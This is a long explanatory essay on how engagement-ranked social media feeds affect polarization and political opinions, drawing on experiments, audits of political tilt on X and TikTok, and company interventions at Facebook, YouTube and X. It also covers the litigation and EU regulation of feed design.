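Even so, the effects are small. Stray's team estimates that a 1.5-degree change would undo about two and a half years of rising polarization, at 0.6 degrees a year. At the faster rate Boxell and colleagues found for the United States after 2000, it would undo a little over a year and a half. These comparisons reflect how slowly polarization rises more than how strongly feeds affect it, and they don't imply that feeds caused the rise. In a recent review that Stray and colleagues cite, other attempts to reduce partisan hostility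 moved people by 5.4 points on average. Most of those attempts were single sessions whose effects may not last, whereas an operator could keep a ranking change running for everyone.

Ethical constraints also bias the evidence. Nyhan's team chose to reduce like-minded content partly because increasing it might have done harm. Only Piccardi's team deliberately made feeds more hostile, and only for a week. So the experiments provide a lower bound on how much a feed could affect hostility. Nobody has measured the effect of the most divisive feed a company could build, and doing so would be unethical.

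### What one person's feed can't show

All these experiments changed some people's feeds and left everyone else's alone. Suppose Ana's feed starts favoring patient, fair-minded posts. The politicians she follows have a million other followers whose feeds haven't changed, so they keep writing insults if insults spread best. If every feed changed at once, the politicians might write differently, and Ana's friends would share different things with her. Comparing Ana with a control user doesn't measure these effects.

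D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026, first released October 2025) studied a small version of the missing feedback loop in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*. They built a site where each participant saw ten articles about the same event, from outlets across the political spectrum, and clicked on one. The participant could then say whether they would like or share it. Each choice changed the order that the next participant saw.

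One version of the site ranked articles by clicks alone and showed everyone the same list. The other counted each like or share as 100 extra clicks and gave left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning readers separate lists.

An invented example shows why the bonus for likes and shares helps extreme articles. Sixty moderates click on a centrist article, and 30% of them like or share it. Forty committed partisans click on a strongly partisan article, and 50% like or share it. Those rates are close to the ones in a preliminary experiment with 432 people. By clicks alone, the centrist article ranks higher, 60 to 40. With a bonus of 100 points for each reader who likes or shares, the centrist article scores 60 + 18 × 100 = 1,860, and the partisan article scores 40 + 20 × 100 = 2,040. The partisan article moves up the list, and milder readers then click on it more often because it is near the top.

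The main experiment had 1,534 participants and covered gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change. In the neutral version, centrist articles had an average rank of 2.4 out of 10. In the other version, they fell to 3.9 for left-leaning readers and 5.5 for right-leaning ones, and clicks on extreme articles from a reader's own side rose by about 20%.

This is good evidence for the loop, though only in a simplified form. The researchers changed the bonus and the personalization together, so only their simulations can separate the two effects, and those suggest that personalization does more to make the two sides' reading differ. Each combination of topic and version had just three separate lists, too few to test any one combination reliably. The experiment recorded which articles people clicked on but not how they felt about the other party, so it shows that ranking can change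 what a whole group reads, but not that it makes the group more hostile.

Stray and colleagues expect that changing a whole platform would reduce polarization more than their experiment did. They reason that less polarized users tend to like and share posts that are less polarizing, and that journalists and politicians would adapt to a ranking that rewarded constructive posts. That seems plausible, but creators would also learn to write whatever the classifier scores as compassionate, and a post can sound kind while encouraging contempt for the other side.

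The experiments would also miss any hostility that feeds have already caused by changing what politicians and creators post, because the control group sees those posts too.

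## Whether feeds change political opinions

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that seven weeks of X's ranked feed moved some users' opinions to the right but left their party loyalties and their hostility toward the other party unchanged. A survey that measures only hostility would miss such changes of opinion, for example about immigration or a foreign war.

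### Switching the algorithm on and off

In 2023, X users could choose between a ranked feed, called "For you", and a chronological one, called "Following". Researchers used the polling firm YouGov to recruit Americans who used X at least several times a month, randomly assigned each of them to one of the feeds, and paid them to stay on it. Between July and September, 4,965 people answered surveys before and after their time on the assigned feed. X had no part in the study.

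Before the experiment, 76% of these people had been using the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. Random assignment therefore made it possible to test both switching the algorithm on and switching it off, whereas Meta's 2020 study had tested only switching it off.

| | Chronological throughout (626 people) | Switched to ranked (580) | Ranked throughout (1,918) | Switched to chronological (1,841) |
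|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Calls investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

(The last row covers only the 2,387 people who shared their account names.)

Switching the algorithm on made people 4.7 points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. Each person's score for priorities appears to move in steps of a third, so the average would rise this much if about one person in seven swapped one priority for a Republican one. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky.

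With many survey questions, a few will show an effect by chance. The researchers therefore combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index, which moved 0.12 standard deviations to the right (95% range 0.04 to 0.21). A shift of that size would take someone from the middle of the sample to a position to the right of about 55% of it.

Switching the algorithm off changed none of these opinions. The sample for that test was three times as large, and the result was precise enough to rule out a leftward shift even a third the size of the rightward one. Switching the algorithm on or off did not change which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties.

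The people who switched to the ranked feed ended up close to those who had used it all along. On Zelensky, the figures are 40.9% and 41.0%. We would expect this if the feed changed people's opinions soon after they started using it and then had little further effect. But people had chosen their own starting feeds, so the comparison between the two starting groups isn't randomized, unlike comparisons within each group.

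### How a feed's influence could outlast its algorithm

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference between the effects of turning the ranked feed on and turning it off to the accounts people follow. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that each of several hundred participants would have seen on each feed. Ranking reduced the share of posts from news organizations from 26.7% to 11.3%, and increased the share from political activists from 21.5% to 27.3% and from entertainment accounts from 42.4% to 51.6%. It increased the share of conservative posts from 14.6% to 17.1% and of liberal posts only from 32.0% to 33.0%. So ranking favored conservative posts, but liberal posts still outnumbered them by about two to one.

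People who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially conservative activists, but not liberal accounts or news outlets. The ranking alone can't explain this difference, because it increased posts from liberal and conservative activists by about the same number of percentage points. Users must have responded differently to the two kinds of posts.

Suppose Ben switches from the chronological "Following" feed to the algorithmic "For you" feed in July, enjoys a conservative commentator's clip and follows him. If Ben switches back in September, he will still see the commentator's posts unless he unfollows him. By the end of the experiment, the "Following" feeds of people who had switched to "For you" contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people assigned to stay on "Following". Someone who has used "For you" for years has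 had far longer to follow such accounts, so switching it off would not give them the feed they would have had without it.

If this is right, Meta's null result doesn't show that Facebook's algorithm never affected anyone's politics. It would also help explain why taking people off a platform altogether can have political effects. People whom researchers paid to leave Facebook in 2018 became less polarized.

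The evidence for these steps is weaker than the evidence for the shift in opinion. Nobody in the experiment switched the algorithmic feed on and then off again, although Nature Asia describes the effects as persisting after users return to a chronological feed. The researchers inferred persistence from long-time users of the algorithmic feed, who kept following the same accounts when they switched it off. The results on following are also based on small numbers. Among participants who began on the chronological feed and shared their account names, roughly 32 who switched to the algorithmic feed followed a conservative account, compared with about 23 who stayed on the chronological feed.

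The new follows may also be too few to explain the whole change in opinion. The share of people following any conservative account rose by 3.7 points, half as much as the shift on Zelensky. People who already followed such accounts may have added more of them, but much of the change in opinion probably came directly from seven weeks of ranked posts. If so, there must be another reason that opinions didn't change when people turned off the ranked feed. Perhaps people who have made up their minds about a war or a court case don't revisit the question when their feed changes. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) calls the asymmetry very surprising at first, so the researchers apparently hadn't predicted it.

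### Twelve hundred people in one summer

The most publicized result depends on the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed, 580 of whom switched. A larger sample might well produce a smaller effect. About 15% of participants reported not sticking to their assigned feed most of the time, which would make the measured effects slightly too small.

People who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news than the rest. Reweighting the sample to remove these differences didn't change the results, but the researchers can't rule out a difference they didn't measure, such as a stronger wish for control. That possibility weakens their explanation of why switching the algorithm off did nothing. It doesn't undermine the finding that switching it on changed opinions among people who had been using the chronological feed, because the researchers chose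 at random who switched.

The shift came almost entirely from Republicans and independents. Democrats, who were 46% of the sample, hardly changed their views, although their feeds also showed more conservative posts. The researchers warn that their sample is too small to compare the parties reliably. Still, the pattern fits what skeptics say about audience demand, because the feed shifted the views of people who were already open to the message.

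The experiment's date also matters, because it took place after Elon Musk bought the platform but about a year before he endorsed Trump. Its questions were about that summer's news, and X has changed how it ranks posts several times since.

Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) collected reactions from four researchers, who all considered the study rigorous. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, thought the results showed people changing particular attitudes while keeping their political identities. She also thought the effect could spread beyond X's own users, about 21% of American adults, because journalists and politicians carry what happens there into other media. Ramón Salaverría, who studies journalism at the University of Navarra, noted that the seven-week study can't show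 the effects of years of exposure. Celia Díaz Catalán of the Complutense University of Madrid added that nobody knows how the ranked feed would affect someone new to the platform, which is an important gap because newcomers start on that feed by default.

### Which way feeds lean

Several audits have asked whether ranked feeds favor one side, without testing whether they change anyone's mind. The usual measure, which Ferenc Huszár and co-authors introduced in Twitter's own study of its feed, first released in 2021, is the amplification ratio. In the version that Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, use, it is

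$$A = \left(\frac{r_{\text{ranked}}}{r_{\text{chronological}}} - 1\right) \times 100\%$$

where each $r$ is the share of posts of a given kind in that feed. If 10% of the posts in Ana's chronological feed are conservative and 12% in her ranked feed are, the ratio is 20%.

A large percentage increase can amount to few extra posts. In the X experiment, conservative posts rose from 5.4% to 9.3% of the political content that Democrats saw, an amplification of 72%. For Republicans and independents, they rose from 52.4% to 54.2%, an amplification of 3%. The two increases were much closer in percentage points, at 3.9 and 1.8.

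Before Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company compared users it had randomly assigned to ranked or chronological feeds. The study found that the ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries, according to Timothy Graham, a communication researcher at Queensland University of Technology. A tilt toward the right therefore did not begin with Musk.

Audits around the 2024 US election also found a tilt, but they used artificial accounts. For *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024), Ye, Luceri and Ferrara ran 120 accounts with different political leanings on X for six weeks and collected more than nine million posts. According to the summary in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), they found that right-leaning accounts benefited most when X recommended posts from people the user didn't follow.

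Morosini and colleagues ran 1,120 accounts on X from November 5 to 28, 2024. The language model GPT-4o controlled each account, playing one of 14 invented American personas whose age, education and politics the researchers had drawn from census and polling data. It read each post and decided whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. Every account used both the ranked feed and the chronological feed every day. The ranked feed amplified right-leaning posts for both left-leaning and right-leaning personas. It didn't significantly amplify left-leaning posts overall, and it showed right-leaning personas fewer of them than the chronological feed did.

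This design separates an account's behavior from the politics the researchers gave it, which is hard to do with real people because the feed has already influenced their past behavior. But each account began by choosing whom to follow from X's own suggestions. If those suggestions leaned right, the chronological feed did too, and the ratio would understate the tilt. The ranked feed also draws on a different pool of posts, so the ratio can't separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of the pool.

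The Republican tilt that Ibrahim and colleagues found on TikTok varied by topic. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* reports that Democratic accounts saw opposing videos mostly about immigration, crime and foreign policy, while Republican accounts saw them mostly about abortion. In the researchers' survey of 1,008 American TikTok users, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report seeing content that favored their own side, which suggests that real users experience a tilt similar to the one found with artificial accounts.

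Feeds don't always lean right. The same team's 2023 audit of YouTube in the United States found a tilt to the left, and bots in France got far more videos from far-left politicians than from far-right ones. These results suggest that the political lean of engagement ranking depends on the platform, the country and the year.

### Engagement, the owner or the supply of posts

People have proposed three explanations for the conservative tilt on X. Conservative posts may get more engagement, the owner may favor them, or there may be more of them to recommend.

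Posts in the X experiment's ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed, which supports the engagement explanation. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome and another of the Science Media Centre's experts, thinks the algorithm promoted highly engaging political posts that happened to be conservative. He describes the change in opinion as a by-product of competition for attention, which is close to the blind-power view.

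*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, a Stanford study by Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), found that X's feed favors posts that conflict with users' stated values. The researchers collected the feeds of 715 American X users in September and October 2024. Posts from accounts people had chosen to follow generally matched their values. In an article republished by Stuff, the researchers write that the feed most often amplified posts about upholding tradition, following rules or keeping society safe.

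People mostly liked and reposted content that matched their values, but they often replied to content that didn't. *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (Gault, 2026) reports that replies made up only 6.8% of interactions but seemed to have an outsized influence on what the feed showed next, particularly for Democrats. X's 2023 formula, which counted a reply as much as 27 likes, would produce a similar effect. If Ana, a Democrat, likes twenty posts about gardening and replies angrily to one about border security, the reply may count for more than all the likes, and her feed could move to the right because she objected to that post.

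This fits the X experiment, in which Democrats' feeds gained conservative posts while their opinions barely moved. But Epstein's study is observational, and he declined to guess why Democrats got more of this material. X may have more right-wing content, or Democrats may be more likely to argue with it. Morosini's accounts couldn't reply to anything, yet the left-leaning ones still got extra right-leaning posts. So a user's own angry replies can't be the only cause, though other people's replies may have raised the scores of those posts for everyone.

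Engagement could also explain the Republican tilt in the TikTok audit, even though the tilt was larger than any of the audit's 48 statistical models predicted. Those models used public totals, such as likes and follower counts. A ranker uses predictions about each viewer, including how long they will watch, which outsiders can't see. The models make it unlikely that popularity alone explains the tilt, but TikTok's predictions of who would keep watching could still have favored Republican videos.

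The timing of events in 2024 gives the owner explanation some support. Graham and Mark Andrejevic found that after July 13, when Musk endorsed Trump, views of Musk's posts rose by 138% and reposts by 238%, far more than for other prominent accounts. Right-leaning accounts also gained more visibility than progressive ones. Graham thinks the platform favored Musk and the right. But someone tried to assassinate Trump the same day, which would have drawn readers to Trump's allies under any ranking. The abrupt jump for Musk's account looks more like intervention than the broader rise for right-leaning accounts does, and owners have ordered boosts for particular accounts before.

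Musk's ownership can't explain the political tilt that Twitter's researchers found before he bought the company, and it is a less natural explanation for the 2023 experiment, which took place before he took a side in the election. In the code X released in 2025, Bekavac and Mayer found labels for political leaning but nothing that used them to rank posts. A company could still favor one side without such a rule by choosing ranking weights that happen to benefit that side.

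The supply explanation is the hardest to test, because outsiders can't see all the posts a ranker had to choose from. Díaz Catalán argues that when the algorithm pushes down traditional media, more radical voices fill the gap, and they will be conservative wherever conservatives are the loudest. Quattrociocchi expects the same system to favor different political views in countries with different media.

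With access to the pool, the operator could measure how much each explanation contributes. Suppose that 55% of the political posts available for Ana's feed one evening are conservative, so a feed drawn from them at random would be too. The operator ranks the same posts by its standard formula and gets 60%. Ana's actual feed is 64% conservative, the only one of these figures an outside auditor would see. Compared with an even split, supply accounts for 5 points and engagement ranking for another 5. The last 4 come from something outside the standard formula, such as a boost for favored accounts or a fault. MediaPost's *X* (2026) reports that X had fixed a problem that may have filled people's main feeds with accounts they didn't follow.

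Researchers without this access can use cruder methods. They can rank the same posts another way, as Milli and colleagues did with users' stated preferences. If a tilt disappeared under that ranking, engagement would be the likely cause, and otherwise the supply of posts would be. They can also compare countries where the left is louder online, or look for sudden changes when a platform is sold or its published weights change. X's 2026 cut to the value of a reply allows such a test. If angry replies had been pulling Democrats' feeds to the right, the tilt in those feeds should now be smaller than in 2024.

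Even a perfect measurement could not fully separate the influence of engagement optimization from the owner's, because someone at the company decided how much weight the ranking formula gives to replies.

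## Who can steer, stop or redirect a feed

The view that companies hold the power assumes that they can control their feeds. A company can turn off its ranking, or change what the ranking rewards, more or less whenever it likes. It can predict much less reliably how a change will affect users and the people who post for them. Even when a company knows what a change would do, it may refuse to make it because of the cost.

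### Switching the ranking off

In February 2018, Facebook turned off News Feed ranking for 0.05% of its users, according to leaked documents that Alex Kantrowitz described in the newsletter *Big Technology* in 2021. These users hid 50% more posts and spent longer scrolling in search of something interesting. They also saw more advertisements, so Facebook earned more from them. But in the company's 2020 experiments, people with chronological feeds spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. People may search harder at first and give up later, or the two versions may have differed too much to compare. Either way, Facebook had to run a test to find out what turning off its ranking would do.

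The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to offer users there at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling them. The law doesn't make that feed the default, and someone who switches to it after years of personalized ranking still follows the accounts that the ranking led them to.

Governments can ban an app, as India did with TikTok in 2020, though much of its users' attention then probably moved to Facebook and Instagram.

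### Facebook's new goal in 2018

Mark Zuckerberg announced in January 2018 that Facebook would favor posts that led to "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family, over posts from businesses and publishers. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021), by Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of The Wall Street Journal, drew on internal documents to report that the company also wanted to reverse a decline in comments, likes and reshares through 2017. Facebook adopted the formula that counted a reshare as thirty likes.

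Facebook received warnings about the new ranking within months. Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, wrote to the company that the ranking rewarded divisive posts and put his staff under pressure to make more of them. Facebook's researchers concluded that publishers and political parties were turning toward outrage and sensationalism. Parties in several European countries also complained, and one Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%.

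That figure is one team's estimate of its own behavior, and parties have reasons to blame an algorithm for their attacks on opponents. A Facebook spokesman told the Journal that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed. Still, the complaint is more credible because the party was admitting something unflattering about itself.

A test on a small group of users would have missed this reaction, and so would the experiments on hostility. In an invented example, a party posts five attacks and five positive messages a week, and each reaches 20,000 people. If Facebook applied a new formula to everyone, an attack would reach 30,000 people and a positive message 10,000. Facebook first tries the formula on 1% of users, and attacks rise from 50% to 75% of what those users see from the party. The party notices nothing, because its other followers see the old feed, so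 it has no reason to change what it posts.

Then Facebook gives everyone the new formula. The party learns that attacks get three times as many views as positive messages, and switches to eight attacks and two positive ones. Its weekly views rise from 200,000 to 260,000. Attacks now account for 240,000 of them, or 92%, compared with 75% in the test.

The story so far fits the blind-power view fairly well. Facebook chose the objective, got consequences it hadn't planned, and learned about them from the people adapting to it. The view fits less well after the warnings arrived. Facebook's researchers proposed removing a part of the formula that boosted posts likely to set off long chains of reshares. The company removed it for posts about politics and health in the spring of 2020. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg didn't want to extend the change to other subjects if it would substantially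 reduce the interactions that the formula was meant to increase. From then on, the company knowingly accepted the side effect.

A smaller change suggests that such changes sometimes reduced engagement less than managers feared. In *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (2021), Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus of The Washington Post reported that Facebook began counting each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes in 2017. Staff raised concerns about the weight years before Facebook cut the angry face's value to zero in September 2020. After the cut, people saw less misinformation and violent material, and their overall activity didn't fall.

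Later changes also had effects Facebook didn't want. The Journal reported in January 2023 that when Facebook tried to show people less political material, established news publishers lost more views than outlets that users trusted less. Complaints about misinformation rose, and donations through Facebook's charity tool fell. These results surprised the company even though by then it had ten years of experience with ranking and more data on its users than any outsider.

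### A calmer feed for an election

Around the 2020 US election, Facebook used temporary changes that its staff called "break glass" measures. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (2020), by Kevin Roose, Mike Isaac and Sheera Frenkel of The New York Times, describes one from the days after the vote. As false claims of fraud spread, Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to the company's internal scores for the quality of news publishers. Outlets such as CNN and NPR became more visible, and partisan pages on the right and left became less so. Some employees asked whether the company could keep the calmer feed. Guy Rosen, an executive, said the changes had always been temporary.

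The same article describes an experiment in which the company trained a model to predict which posts users would consider "bad for the world", and then moved those posts down. This reduced objectionable posts, but people also opened Facebook less often, so the company adopted a weaker version that did not reduce visits.

Facebook had lifted many of its emergency measures by January 6, 2021, when a crowd attacked the US Capitol. It restored some of them that day. The company has said that the people who carried out the attack are responsible for it.

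In these episodes, Facebook looks much more like the owner of a tool. It could move the feed in a chosen direction within days, with roughly the results it expected. The obstacle was the loss of visits. Nobody outside the company knows exactly how large that loss was, so we can't tell whether competition forced Facebook's decision or managers just preferred more visits.

A few weeks of emergency ranking are also weak evidence of what a permanent version would do, because publishers had no time to adapt.

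### YouTube's borderline videos

YouTube announced in January 2019 that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples included miracle cures for serious illnesses and claims that the Earth is flat. The company expected the change to affect less than 1% of videos. Human reviewers rated sample videos, and YouTube used their ratings to train a model to find similar ones. The videos stayed on the site, and subscribers could still see them.

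In December 2019, YouTube reported that Americans spent 70% less time watching such videos through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to, but it published no data to check the figure against. Marc Faddoul, Guillaume Chaslot and Hany Farid provided a partial check in *A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos* (2020). They collected about eight million recommendations over 15 months and used a classifier to count the conspiracy videos among them. Recommendations of these videos had fallen by about 70% by the spring of 2019, then rose again and ended about 40% below their level at the announcement.

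The researchers' program wasn't logged in to an account, so it couldn't record what YouTube recommended to someone who already watched conspiracy videos. They also defined a conspiracy video differently from how YouTube defined a borderline one, so the two 70% figures measure different things.

This is the best example of a company deliberately changing what its recommender does while keeping engagement as its main goal. YouTube only had to recognize these videos and lower their scores, not understand why the system had favored them. The partial rebound may have happened because creators learned to avoid the classifier or because YouTube loosened it, and it suggests that this kind of control needs constant upkeep. The change affected so few videos that YouTube lost little viewing, so it doesn't show that YouTube would have accepted a large loss.

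### The owner's own posts

Elon Musk's intervention at Twitter, now called X, is a clear example of an owner steering a feed. In February 2023, his post about the Super Bowl got about 9 million views, while a similar one by President Biden got about 29 million. *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system for showing you all his tweets first* (2023), by Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer, reports that Musk's cousin woke engineers in the middle of the night to ask for urgent help, and that about 80 people worked on the problem. By the next afternoon, the system was letting Musk's posts past its usual filters and multiplying their scores by 1,000.

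Many users then found their feeds full of Musk's posts. Platformer reported that the company later lowered the multiplier but kept an artificial boost. A few days earlier, Musk had fired an engineer who suggested that views of his posts had dropped because the public was losing interest in him. Musk gave technical explanations for the drop, including a fault in how the system counted the users who had blocked an account.

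Here the owner, Musk, chose the result, ordered it and got it within a day, which is a pure example of the instrument view. Even so, he could not make people like the posts he forced them to see, and neither he nor his staff seems to have been sure why his views had fallen. The multiplier of 1,000 also required no knowledge of how the ranking worked, because it overrode the ranking.

The case doesn't settle whether Musk's company caused the rightward tilt of its feed. A boost for one account is easy to order and, as this case showed, easy to notice, but outsiders would find it much harder to detect a change that favored one political side by a few percentage points.

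### TikTok's algorithm changes hands

A 2024 US law tried to change who controls TikTok's American feed by requiring its Chinese parent, ByteDance, to sell the American business or see it shut down. The law also barred the new business from cooperating with ByteDance on running the recommendation algorithm, because members of Congress feared that China's government could use the feed to influence Americans. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, relying mainly on the government's concern about the data TikTok collects.

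In January 2026, TikTok announced that a new joint venture had taken over its US operation. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each hold 15%, and ByteDance keeps 19.9%. The venture is responsible for retraining the algorithm, which Oracle stores, on American users' data. ByteDance also keeps the advertising and online shopping businesses, which earn money from the attention the feed attracts. American officials had said in September 2025 that the new owners would license a copy of ByteDance's algorithm. China has restricted exports of this kind of technology since 2020, so the transfer also needed the Chinese government's consent.

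The transfer divides roles that usually belong to one company. ByteDance designed the system and still profits from it, the joint venture can retrain and change it, and two governments set conditions on the deal. The sale mainly changed who can alter the feed from now on. If the new owners keep the same objective, retraining on American data may change the feed itself very little, because American behavior already shaped what Americans saw.

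Within days, users complained that the app was suppressing videos critical of the Trump administration, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called for a review. The joint venture blamed a power failure at a data center. Outsiders cannot always tell a fault from a deliberate change, and new ownership alone does not fix that.

In these cases, owners most reliably got what they wanted when they could specify which posts to promote or demote, such as Musk's own posts or borderline videos. The results surprised them more often when they changed a general objective, because millions of people then adjusted to it.

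### American courts and the design of apps

US law mostly protects platforms from liability for what their users post, and courts disagree about whether that protection covers recommendations. In 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that TikTok's recommendations were its own expression, in a case about a ten-year-old girl who died after copying a dangerous challenge from her feed. The next year, another appeals court ruled in Meta's favor in a case about radicalization on Facebook.

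Many plaintiffs have avoided the question by suing over design. In the first of these cases to reach a verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent on March 25, 2026, and awarded a young woman \$6 million. According to Scientific American, the jury found that the companies had negligently designed features such as infinite scroll and autoplay and had failed to warn users of the risks. Campaigners quoted in Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) hailed the verdict as the end of the industry's free rein over children.

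Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that the judge refused to overturn the verdict. Both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) and its later report on YouTube's appeal.

The verdict held the companies responsible for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care, so the plaintiff did not need to prove that anyone had intended to harm her. But infinite scroll and autoplay are features that people designed and could remove at any time, so the verdict gives much less guidance on who is responsible for what a ranking model has learned.

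Most later cases have ended before a jury could decide them. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that the next two teenagers chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims, and so did the first school district. In the second Los Angeles trial, which began in late October, Meta settled with both plaintiffs. TikTok and YouTube had already done so, which left only Snap, the owner of Snapchat. Thousands of similar lawsuits are still waiting. (The \$25 billion penalty that a New Mexico judge imposed on Meta in October concerned privacy and hate speech, not the design of its feeds.)

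California also passed a law in 2024 that restricts companies from showing minors personalized "addictive feeds" without a parent's consent. Meta (2025) sued the state's attorney general in federal court over it. The platforms rely on freedom of expression, as they did in *Moody v. NetChoice*.

### A settlement that depends on rivals

The largest American case ended on August 26, 2026, eight days into a trial in Oakland, when Meta agreed to pay up to \$18 billion to settle claims by nearly every state (Ortutay, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states*). The California Attorney General had accused Meta of deploying features that drive compulsive use by children and of misleading the public about the risks. A federal judge approved a \$17.1 billion deal with 29 of the states (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*).

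Most of the known terms concern when and how teenagers use the apps. Meta will block teenagers' access from midnight to 6 a.m. for five years, then from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. for another five, according to the Daily Journal. By default, teenagers will not get notifications during school hours or see how many likes a post has. Parents can override these settings. Meta must also check users' ages, and an independent auditor will evaluate the safety features. California's attorney general says his office will seek to hold Meta in contempt of court if it fails to make the changes, Stocktonia reports.

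The ranking itself gets less attention. Stocktonia describes a teenager whose Instagram feed showed him frightening posts about his acne. He urged Meta to make a nonpersonalized feed the default for teenagers, so the deal evidently leaves that feed optional. Experience with other optional controls suggests that few teenagers will choose it.

According to Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*, Meta will pay about 30% of the settlement money, some \$5.3 billion, only if TikTok and YouTube adopt the same safety measures and make similar payments. If they do, Meta will also tighten its default time limits and lengthen the nightly block. Meta (2026) says that the protections will work properly only if its competitors have them too.

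Meta benefits from binding its rivals to the same rules, but its argument from competition, here written into a contract with a price attached, has some support. When John List paid people to use Instagram less, TikTok and YouTube gained far more of the freed time than their usual share. If teenagers behave the same way, a nightly block on Instagram alone would send some of them to TikTok at midnight. They would sleep no more, and Meta would lose money.

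The settlement also shows the limits of that argument, because Meta agreed to most of the payment and to the basic restrictions regardless of what its rivals do. It would not have signed if it could not restrict its feed alone. Legal pressure changed what Meta was willing to give up, although its market had not changed.

### Europe's duty to look

In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) explains that the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess whether the design of their recommender systems contributes to serious risks, and then to reduce those risks effectively. A company can therefore break the law by failing to find out what its feed does, so not having foreseen an effect is a poor defense.

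The European Commission, which enforces the law against the largest platforms, issued three findings on feeds in 2026. All of them are preliminary.

| Date | Company | The Commission's concern | What it asked for, if stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 6 | TikTok | Infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and a highly personalized recommender encourage compulsive use | Phase out infinite scroll, add effective breaks and adapt the recommender |
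| July 10 | Meta | The same features on Instagram and Facebook | Turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add breaks and make the recommender "less engagement-oriented" |
| November 6 | TikTok | The "For You" feed repeatedly shows vulnerable users videos about sadness, isolation or body image | Not stated in the short announcement |

In its preliminary February finding, the European Commission criticized TikTok for ignoring signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors stay on the app at night (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). TikTok replied that the findings are "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). It also rejected the November finding as "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*,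 2026).

The companies can examine the evidence and respond before the Commission decides whether to confirm a finding. If it does, it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. ByteDance reportedly hoped for sales of as much as \$186 billion in 2025, which would make its maximum fine about \$11 billion. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) argues that the July finding against Meta has a contestable legal basis and matters more as strategy and symbolism. In January, the Commission also widened its investigation of X to cover the company's recommender, including its move to a Grok-based system.

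The November finding concerns an effect a feed can have even when no single video breaks a rule. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* explains that the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of it the feed recommends. Forty sad videos in a row might harm a teenager even if one would not.

In its 2025 risk report, which Isola analyzed, TikTok admits that repeatedly watching videos its rules permit can harm people. The company uses what it calls dispersion models to avoid showing too many similar videos in a row, but it doesn't disclose in the report how much repetition it allows. TikTok rates the risk medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them, and partly justifies the lower rating by the number of rule-breaking videos it has removed.

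Those removals can't show whether dispersion works. TikTok could delete 10,000 videos that encourage self-harm while a lonely fifteen-year-old still sees thirty permitted videos about loneliness in an evening. Isola argues that TikTok should measure how often, and for how long, people get such runs of videos. The company has the data to do this but has chosen not to publish the result.

Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, draws on Amnesty International's research into TikTok and wants binding rules on design instead of case-by-case fixes. Rules would be easiest to write for infinite scroll and autoplay, since an inspector can see whether an app has them. A recommender's objective is harder to regulate. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) asks Meta to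 make its systems less engagement-oriented but does not say how to measure that.

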